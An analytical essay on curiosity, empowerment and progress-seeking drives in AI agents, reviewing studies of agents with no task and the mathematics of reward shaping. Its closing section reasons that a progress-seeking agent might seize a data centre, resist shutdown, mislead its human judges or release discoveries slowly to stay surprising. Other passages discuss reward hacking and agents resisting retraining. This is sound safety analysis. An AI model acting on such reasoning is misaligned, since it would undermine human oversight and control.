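Bostrom suggests that people often let their goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. An agent unsure of its goals could prepare for several possible ones. Tarsney lists information and open options among the things researchers have proposed as useful for most goals, and POWER averages over possible goals for a similar reason.

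Uncertainty about what it will want gives an agent a reason to keep the options it is likely to use, but not to collect as many as possible. Suppose an agent has to choose between the control room, where it can make a screen show A, B, C or D, and the blank room, where the screen always shows 0. Only after choosing does it find out which of the five it wants to see. Seeing the right one is worth 1 and seeing anything else is worth nothing. If all five are equally likely, the control room is worth 0.8 on average and the blank room 0.2. If the agent is already 90% sure that it will want to see 0, the blank room is worth 0.9 and the control room 0.1. An agent whose goal was empowerment would still pick the control room, because it has more options there.

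An agent preparing for unknown tasks would likewise seek knowledge of laws that bear on many of them, rather than count grains of sand. It might also discard abilities it no longer needed. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

He does expect some agents to value better reasoning very highly, especially an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. Such an agent could behave for a long time just like one that valued knowledge for its own sake.

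All this assumes that the agent cares whether its later goals succeed. An agent trying to work out what it has wanted all along does care, but one that expects somebody to replace its goals may not. For example, a chess robot has no reason to buy a stamp album today, even if someone will switch its goal to stamp collecting tomorrow. An agent with no goals at all, not even the goal of satisfying its future ones, has no reason to prepare for anything.

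### Drives favoured by selection

No animal chose its drives. Evolution produced them, and it might produce curiosity even if no agent would have a reason to adopt it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that many different reward functions can outperform a reward for the task itself, even in simple problems. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, then defined an optimal reward by its effect on evolutionary success. If F(h) is the fitness of an agent whose life follows the history h, the optimal reward function is

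r* = the r that maximises E[ F(h) | the agent learns from r ]

The average covers all the environments the agent might have to live in. In two computer experiments, the best rewards produced both intrinsic and extrinsic motivation.

Intrinsic rewards can help because an agent can't always foresee what it will need. Suppose food appears after three steps, but only for agents that can predict the screen in the code room. Agents that care only about food and don't know this have no reason to prefer any room, so about one in four will go there. Agents rewarded for information gain will all go there, and evolution will favour them even though the information isn't food. But an agent that knew about the food would go to the code room without any curiosity, and the curious agents would starve if the food appeared only in the blank room.

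Selection therefore favours a drive where it makes up for something the agent can't work out for itself. Agents may need such drives less as they get better at planning.

Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, conclude from this evolutionary view that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, ordered by how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. Eating would be near the direct end and play nearer the indirect end.

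Developers also select among AI systems, but for different qualities. Drexler (2025) points out in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and developers keep the designs and training methods that work. Nothing in this process rewards a system for surviving. He compares it to breeding domestic animals such as dairy cattle, which give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to look after them.

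Curiosity could still spread among AI systems if it made them more useful, as it can help game-playing agents that rarely receive a reward. But developers would favour only as much exploration as helped with the tasks they cared about. People would soon stop using an assistant that kept leaving its work to explore more interesting subjects. Drexler adds that training a system to win a game doesn't give it a desire to play.

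### Agents that set their own goals

Some existing agents choose their own goals. Cédric Colas and colleagues survey them in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Autotelic agents (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") generate both their own goals and the signals they learn from. An ordinary goal-conditioned agent in the control room could learn to produce A, B, C or D on request. An autotelic agent would also pick the letter, check whether it had succeeded and reward itself accordingly.

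Autotelic agents choose their goals using a rule that their designers chose. MAGELLAN, for example, followed its learning progress because its developers had built it to do so. Designers could let an agent rewrite this rule too, but the agent would need another rule to decide whether the new version was better. However many levels of rules the designers add, the agent can't have chosen the top rule, which must come from the designers, from training or from chance.

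*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that starts working by itself when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. In one overnight session, it was given no specific task and chose its own from built-in routines for checking the system and improving itself. Its developers allowed it to inspect things, write reports, make tools and do reversible maintenance, but not to publish anything, make payments or change the system destructively. The session shows that an agent can find useful work without instructions, but its developers had already decided what kinds of work it would look for.

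Even when an agent can choose more freely, its choices may reveal little about what it prefers. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a language-model agent solved its self-chosen tasks very well but sometimes set itself the same task again because it had not recorded that the task was done. It chose more varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to store each task with its actions and outcome. An observer who saw only the repetition might have concluded that the agent preferred that task.

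### Systems that act only when asked

Drexler doubts that a capable system needs goals of its own. He describes current systems as having "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or role. Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that if nobody asks them anything, they'll "just sit there impassively until the end of time". If so, a system with no task would not adopt any of these drives.

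Drexler's claim is narrower than his title suggests. In a revised version from January 2026, *The Resource Frame*, he accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and that, if they do, the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct. He denies that training produces a basic drive to survive by default, and argues that developers can build highly capable systems that people can still steer. This last claim requires only that some such designs work, and developers may choose others. Tarsney thinks they will probably build increasingly agentic systems, which could be enormously valuable as substitutes for human labour.

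Soares makes a different objection in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. An agent that works on a project for months has to keep finding ways around obstacles to reach the result, and this persistence is much of what we mean by wanting something. In the discussion of the essay, one participant agreed that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or a surrounding program tries to give them some. Both claims could be true, since an agent can persist during a task and want nothing afterwards.

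*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stop when they no longer have a usable task. It took 400 situations from the middle of tasks in a simulated household, a science game and an online shop, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and collected ten responses from each model in each situation. The models often kept acting. They could still see the original operating instructions and everything that had happened so far, so they may have been continuing a task that somebody else had started.

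### Time, tools and no task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents that had no task from the start. It ran six models from 2025 three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, which became its input for the next. The model could save and search memories and message a human operator, who only replied to its messages. It couldn't run code or act on the outside world.

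Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some developed philosophical ideas about their own nature:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
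| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 started with ant colonies and invented a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that warn ants away from bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea and found four bugs by working through the code without running it. One Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. A Claude Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and ended by discussing how a limited life can have meaning.

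No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue after its session ended. This is only weak evidence that such agents don't seek power. If each run had a one-in-seven chance of producing a request for more capabilities, 18 independent runs would produce none about 6% of the time. The agents also had almost nothing to control except their own notes.

The agents also had something of a task. According to the system prompt, they could do what they wanted, but they were designed for "continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. The Gemini agent that predicted its own action had earlier defined curiosity as a drive to reduce uncertainty. By then, the operator had told it that the purpose was to see what an agent would investigate if it were free.

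*Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents more to work with by placing them in simulated public services with records they could read. With open-ended instructions, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or chose their own task in only 18.7%. When given an explicit task, they produced a document in 86.0% of runs but read the relevant records in only 50.0%.

The agents spent 27.3% of their turns re-reading files and only 7.9% reading the service records for the first time. An agent seeking information gain would benefit from re-reading a file only if it had forgotten the contents, so the amount of reading doesn't by itself show curiosity.

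The agents' surroundings also affected whether they waited for orders. In 32.4% of open-ended runs in the public-service scenarios, the agents said they needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in a sandbox with no such context. Boudry's prediction therefore seems to hold better in settings that look like a workplace than in an empty sandbox.

### How much is imitation?

Szeider thinks that training on human writing most plausibly explains what his agents did, since that writing includes research plans, philosophical essays and stories about machines that reflect on their own existence. Drexler likewise notes that language models learn to model people who want to survive and gain power, and can reproduce these patterns when the context prompts them to.

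Imitation of training text can't easily explain why GPT-5 always chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, since both models probably learned from much of the same writing. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a strong bias from training towards completing tasks. He also ran all the models at low temperatures, which reduces the randomness of their output and would make repeated runs more alike. However, Grok 4 still followed a different pattern in each run at a temperature of zero.

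The goals a model says it would pursue if it were free depend partly on its latest training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models what they would do if they had total agency or no one controlled them. Models that researchers had misaligned through extra training on trivia gave answers such as world domination and personal power. As the title indicates, what the models said about themselves changed again when the researchers realigned them.

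Language models may also have learned human explorers' habits imperfectly. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that the models choose goals differently from people when directing their own learning.

A stricter test of imitation would use a world that no training text describes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) puts agents in such a world without a reward or curriculum. The researchers test whether the agents' activities help them with goals they receive later, and edit the agents' written memories to see what difference the memories make. An agent can't copy an account of exploring a world that didn't exist during its training, but it could still apply general exploration habits learned from text.

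Imitated habits could matter as much in practice as a drive, because an agent that explores out of habit still uses resources and changes its surroundings. But experiments so far suggest that a different prompt or further training can alter what these agents do or say they want. An agent that had adopted curiosity as a final goal would have a reason to resist both.

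## Does any of these drives amount to seeking progress?

An agent with one of these drives might appear to seek progress, as a scientist or an athlete does, but researchers have no settled definition of progress-seeking to check this against. The nearest established term is the "progress drive", which Kaplan and Oudeyer's *The progress drive hypothesis* (2007) uses to interpret early imitation. Their *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation* (2007) suggests that children play and explore because they are motivated to progress in learning, and that they are drawn to activities where they can expect their prediction errors to fall. This is the same drive as learning progress, and it doesn't require the improvement to last or to matter to anyone else.

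### Four conditions

Under the definition proposed here, an agent seeks progress if what moves it is lasting improvement in something that it can't fake and that other people would also count as improvement. A drive has to meet four conditions:

1. The agent earns its reward by improving, not by holding a good position.
2. Gains have to last, so the agent can't profit by losing something and regaining it.
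3. The agent can't raise its score by choosing or making easy material.
4. People other than the agent would count the result as progress if they knew about it.

An agent that seeks empowerment may be doing well in the control room, but it isn't making progress, because it gets the same reward for its thousandth step there as for its first.

A reward for progress should favour gains that last. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in slides on reward shaping, gives a simplified version in which the agent loses 1 point for each step and gets an extra 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then give a net gain of 1 point, so the agent does better by going back and forth forever than by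 collecting the 100 points at the goal. If it loses an extra 3 points for stepping back, the round trip gives a net loss of 2. *Event2Reward* (2026) applies the same idea to robots, whose estimated progress should fall when they lose something they had achieved.

Easy material is a problem because an agent can get better results on it without becoming more capable, just as a runner who times herself on ever shorter courses can set a new record every week without getting any faster. An agent that solves encrypted puzzles of its own making can improve its results in much the same way.

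Finally, someone could learn the position of every grain of sand on a beach and remember it for life. The improvement would be real, and strangers could test it by picking grains at random, but few would call it progress. This last condition, that people would call the improvement progress, is the vaguest of the four. People disagree about whether a more destructive weapon is progress, for example, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts.

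### The drives compared

The table gives each drive's score for 12 steps in each room, in the order blank, static, code and control.

| Drive | Scores in the four rooms | Rewards improvement | Gains have to last | Easy material doesn't help | Others would count it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0, 12, 3, 0 | No | No | No | No |
| Information gain | 0, 0, 3, 0 | Yes | Only if the agent can't erase its memory | No | Sometimes |
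| Compression progress | 0, 0, 4, 0 | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Signed learning progress | 0, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes | Only if others set the tasks | Sometimes |
| Absolute learning progress | 0, 2.2, 1, 0 | Partly | No | No | Sometimes |
| Empowerment | 0, 0, 0, 2 | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Another person's empowerment | 0, 0, 0, 2 | No | Yes | No | Often |
| Causal path entropy | 0, 12, 3, 24 | No | Yes | No | No |
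| Maximum occupancy | 24, 24, 24, 24 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Progress on a hidden test | 0, 0, 3, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the test stays hidden | If people choose the test well |

The learning-progress scores add up all the comparisons an agent can make using averages of three guesses. The other scores are in bits. For compression progress, the agent first expects coin flips in the code room, then finds a rule that takes 5 bits to write down. Maximum occupancy counts only the variety of actions. The hidden test requires the agent to give the cycle in the code room.

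Information gain fails on easy material because an agent can create facts for itself to discover. If the order of a shuffled pack of cards counts as something to learn, the agent gains about 226 bits each time it shuffles the pack and looks through it.

Compression progress is more surprising, because its formula does subtract losses. Suppose the agent in the code room erases its rule after 12 steps, treats the next 100 symbols as coin flips and then notices the cycle again. It loses 4 bits when it erases the rule, because its record grows from 8 bits to 12. When it rediscovers the rule, the record shrinks from 112 bits back to 8, so it gains 104. Overall, the agent gains 100 bits more than it would have if it had kept the rule.

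Progress on a hidden test comes closest to meeting all four conditions, as long as the test measures something people value. Even then, it's unclear whether an agent with this drive seeks progress or only a high score.

### Wanting progress and wanting a high level

Suppose an agent's skill starts at 3, rises to 8 and falls to 6. If losses count, its rewards are 5 and −2. As on the hidden test, they add up to the overall change, which here is the final level of 6 minus the starting level of 3. For any quantity X measured over T steps,

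Σ (Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁) = X_T − X₀

An agent can't change the starting level of X, so only the final level can affect its choices. Without discounting, seeking progress in X is therefore the same as wanting X to be high at the end. For example, an agent that seeks progress in medicine will make the same choices as one that wants medicine to end up as good as possible.

Under signed progress, a life that rises from 1 to 6 scores 5, and a life spent entirely at 6 scores 0. Someone who loves improving might also think the rising life is better. But an agent already at 6 gains nothing by dropping to 1 and climbing back, because the drop subtracts 5 and the climb adds 5. The preference for improvement would matter only if the agent could choose where to start.

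Rewarding progress still differs from rewarding the current skill level at every step. An agent that receives 6 points per step for a skill level of 6 earns more by running longer, while one rewarded for progress earns nothing more until it improves. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task.

### Potential-based shaping and discounting

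Engineers met the same mathematics when they tried to help agents learn tasks faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is a number that designers attach to each situation, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The agent moves from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor. Adding F to the task reward doesn't change which policies are best. The reason is that the discounted extra rewards telescope:

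Σ γᵗ [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded and the agent runs indefinitely, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, unless more is known about the environment, any other added reward can make a worse policy look best, except one that only rescales the task reward.

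This is useful for an agent with a task, because the extra reward can guide it while it learns without changing what it ultimately tries to do. *BAMDP Shaping* extends the theorem to rewards for learning, with a potential that depends on everything the agent has experienced. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for converting curiosity rewards into this form. But if an agent has no task, every policy earns the same total from F, so F gives it no reason to do anything.

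Ordinary progress, X′ − X, leaves out the γ. We can split it into two parts:

X′ − X = (γX′ − X) + (1 − γ)X′

The part in brackets has the form of F, so it has no effect on the agent's choices over an unlimited future. Only (1 − γ)X′ affects them, and it is a small reward for the agent's level at every step. With γ = 0.9, a skill of 8 gives a reward of 0.8 per step. Discounting therefore changes the agent from one that cares only about its final level to one that wants a high level throughout, and preferably soon. The agent still doesn't want progress for its own sake.

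Discounting also weakens the requirement that gains last. An agent that gains 5 points and loses them ten steps later still keeps 3.26 points of discounted reward, about 65% of what it would have earned by keeping the skill forever. Keeping the skill would earn more, but the agent might choose a quick improvement that fades over a slower one that lasts.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when an agent runs for a limited time, the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end. For the agent whose skill went from 3 to 8 to 6, this would mean subtracting the remaining 6 points when it stops. Without discounting, its total reward would then be −3 whatever route its skill took. In this case, rewarding signed progress gives an agent a drive only because the reward omits this final subtraction.

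Some developers now depart from the theorem on purpose. *Tev* (2026) rewards AI agents for partial progress on long tasks, because an attempt that gets halfway should score higher than one that gets nowhere. Any successful attempt still outscores any failed one. A scoring program separate from the final check compares the agent's files with the correct intermediate and final results. None of the cheating methods the researchers tried earned any reward. This approach requires knowing the correct results in advance, so it can't be used for an agent making discoveries.

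### Fixed tests and growing tests

A fixed test makes progress hard to fake but limits how much progress an agent can make. An agent that scores 60 out of 100 can gain at most 40 more points, after which it has no more progress to seek. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where learning stagnates once an environment stops producing new challenges.

Adding questions would keep the agent learning, but it's hard to decide how to score them. Suppose a test has ten questions and the agent has learned to answer eight, so its error rate is 20%. Adding ten questions it can't answer raises its error rate to 60%. If the agent loses reward for this increase, it has a reason to stop people from adding questions. If it doesn't, it has a reason to get people to add as many easy questions as possible, since it can earn more reward by learning to answer each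 one.

Compression progress takes the second approach. The agent's history grows with every observation, but the formula doesn't subtract the bits that new observations add, so an agent can gain reward by forgetting its rule while new symbols accumulate. Subtracting those bits would remove this loophole but would also remove all the reward for learning. An agent that started with an empty record could then never score above zero.

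Designers could instead let people who don't depend on the agent choose the new questions. For example, mathematicians might add each year's most important unsolved problems. But a capable agent's published work would influence which problems they thought important, even if the agent wasn't trying to influence them. The more useful its work became, the harder it would be to keep the test independent of the agent.

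Choosing the questions early doesn't solve this either, because nobody can foresee every kind of progress. *TerraLingua* (2026) notes that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to decide in advance what to measure, while open-ended systems produce novelty that nobody can fully anticipate. An astronomy test written before the telescope would have had no questions about the moons of Jupiter.

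### Progress as an observer sees it

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that doesn't need a fixed list of questions. They consider a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as inventions, research papers or strategies for a game. An observer studies the first t artifacts and tries to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

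- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, there is always a later artifact that is less predictable, but studying more of the past makes any given artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them surprising and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new in them.

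None of the four rooms is open-ended under this definition. Coin flips never become easier to predict, and an observer learns nothing new in the code room after seeing three symbols. A television that somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

The definition replaces the fixed test with a learning observer, whose expectations change as the system produces more. The observer must still choose the measure of error in advance, without knowing the system. Hughes and colleagues point out that otherwise the observer could ignore what the system made and invent novel, learnable artifacts of its own.

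Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it. AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go partly by playing against itself, is open-ended for human experts, but it would not be for an oracle that already knew perfect play. An average player would eventually stop being able to learn from it. Hughes and colleagues also allow a system to be its own observer. Such a system could judge itself open-ended even if nobody else understood its work, so it could meet their definition without producing anything that other people would count as progress. They argue that human observers must come first for safety.

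Whether an agent counts as open-ended also depends on the period considered. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month before they began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended over that horizon.

*ROTATE* (2025) argues that its method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners meets both of the definition's requirements. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition to identify risks to the observer, but notes that it makes novelty subjective.

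A more serious criticism is that something can be novel and learnable without being an improvement. A television serial could become harder and harder to predict while rewarding viewers who had watched the earlier episodes. It could do this forever without improving anyone's knowledge or abilities outside the story. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, where they argue that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without gaining information that helps it perform better.

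### Counting useful information

Zhu and Van Roy propose to measure how much information an agent needs for its level of success. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the rewards, and A for the agent's choice. The bit-equivalent of an average reward ρ is

B(ρ) = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

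The bit-equivalent of a reward is the least information about the world that a choice must reflect to earn that reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its rewards at a steady rate.

By this measure, an agent can learn an unlimited amount without making any lasting progress. Suppose each of the four buttons in the control room gave a fixed reward with infinitely many decimal places. Pressing one button once would reveal infinitely many bits. But choosing the best of four buttons never takes more than 2 bits, so the useful information would stop growing almost immediately. Infinitely many buttons wouldn't guarantee lasting progress either. If their average rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, the bit-equivalent after a million presses is at most about 20 bits.

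Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended problem. The agent faces an endless row of switches and can turn on any finite number of them. Each switch adds its own value to the reward, and these values have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Most switches therefore lower the reward, and turning on unfamiliar ones at random lowers it on average. An agent that knew the values would turn on only the switches that raise the reward, and would gain about 0.083 per switch on average, counting those it left off. An agent can therefore keep improving by learning the values of more switches.

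An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can never exceed 100 bits, while one that applies a standard exploration method to the whole row tries to turn on infinitely many switches at once. Zhu and Van Roy's agent succeeds by starting with a few switches and gradually considering more. The test grows with the agent, but the agent can't steer it towards easy material because the row and its rewards are fixed from outside.

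However, the definition applies only where somebody has already specified a reward, which an agent with no task doesn't have. The measure can therefore show whether an agent keeps gaining useful information only after someone else has decided what is useful. The definition also covers only bandits, where the agent's choices don't change the world, and designers have to decide how fast the agent extends its learning. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge these last two limitations.

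### Would a progress-seeking agent seek power?

An agent that met all four conditions would, in effect, want some quantity X to be high, so the usual argument for instrumental convergence applies to it as it does to an agent with any other goal. More computers, laboratories and time would usually help it raise X, and none of the four conditions requires it to give anything up to get them.

A fixed test would limit this motive but not remove it. If the agent could raise its final score from 95 to 96 by taking over a data centre, it would have no reason to forgo that small gain unless the takeover had a downside. Once it reached 100, it would gain nothing more by running, so it would not resist being switched off. While it was running, though, it would still protect its memory, because forgetting would lower its score. If designers subtracted its whole score at shutdown, as potential-based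 shaping requires, it would have a strong reason to avoid shutdown.

A test that kept growing would give the agent a reason to keep acquiring resources indefinitely and to control whoever wrote the questions. Mittal and Gupta describe their result about hidden tests as a condition on measurement, not a guarantee of safety.

The requirement that other people count the result as progress does not by itself solve the problem. An agent rewarded according to people's actual judgements would have a reason to keep some people around as judges, but it could also mislead them or choose judges who were easy to impress. It could meet Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness by making all its discoveries at once and releasing them slowly, in an order that kept people surprised and learning. Hughes and colleagues also note that open-ended systems are hard to direct because they are unpredictable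 by design, and that nobody yet knows how to steer one towards a goal without making it less open-ended.

Even honest and well-informed judges might approve of the result but not of how the agent got it. A cure for a disease is progress even if the agent experimented on unwilling patients to find it. People could avoid this problem by judging everything the agent changed, so that harm to patients and loss of human control counted as steps backwards. An agent that seeks progress in this broader sense would have a reason not to take control from people. But that reason would come from including human control in X, so an agent that simply wanted X to be high would have it too.
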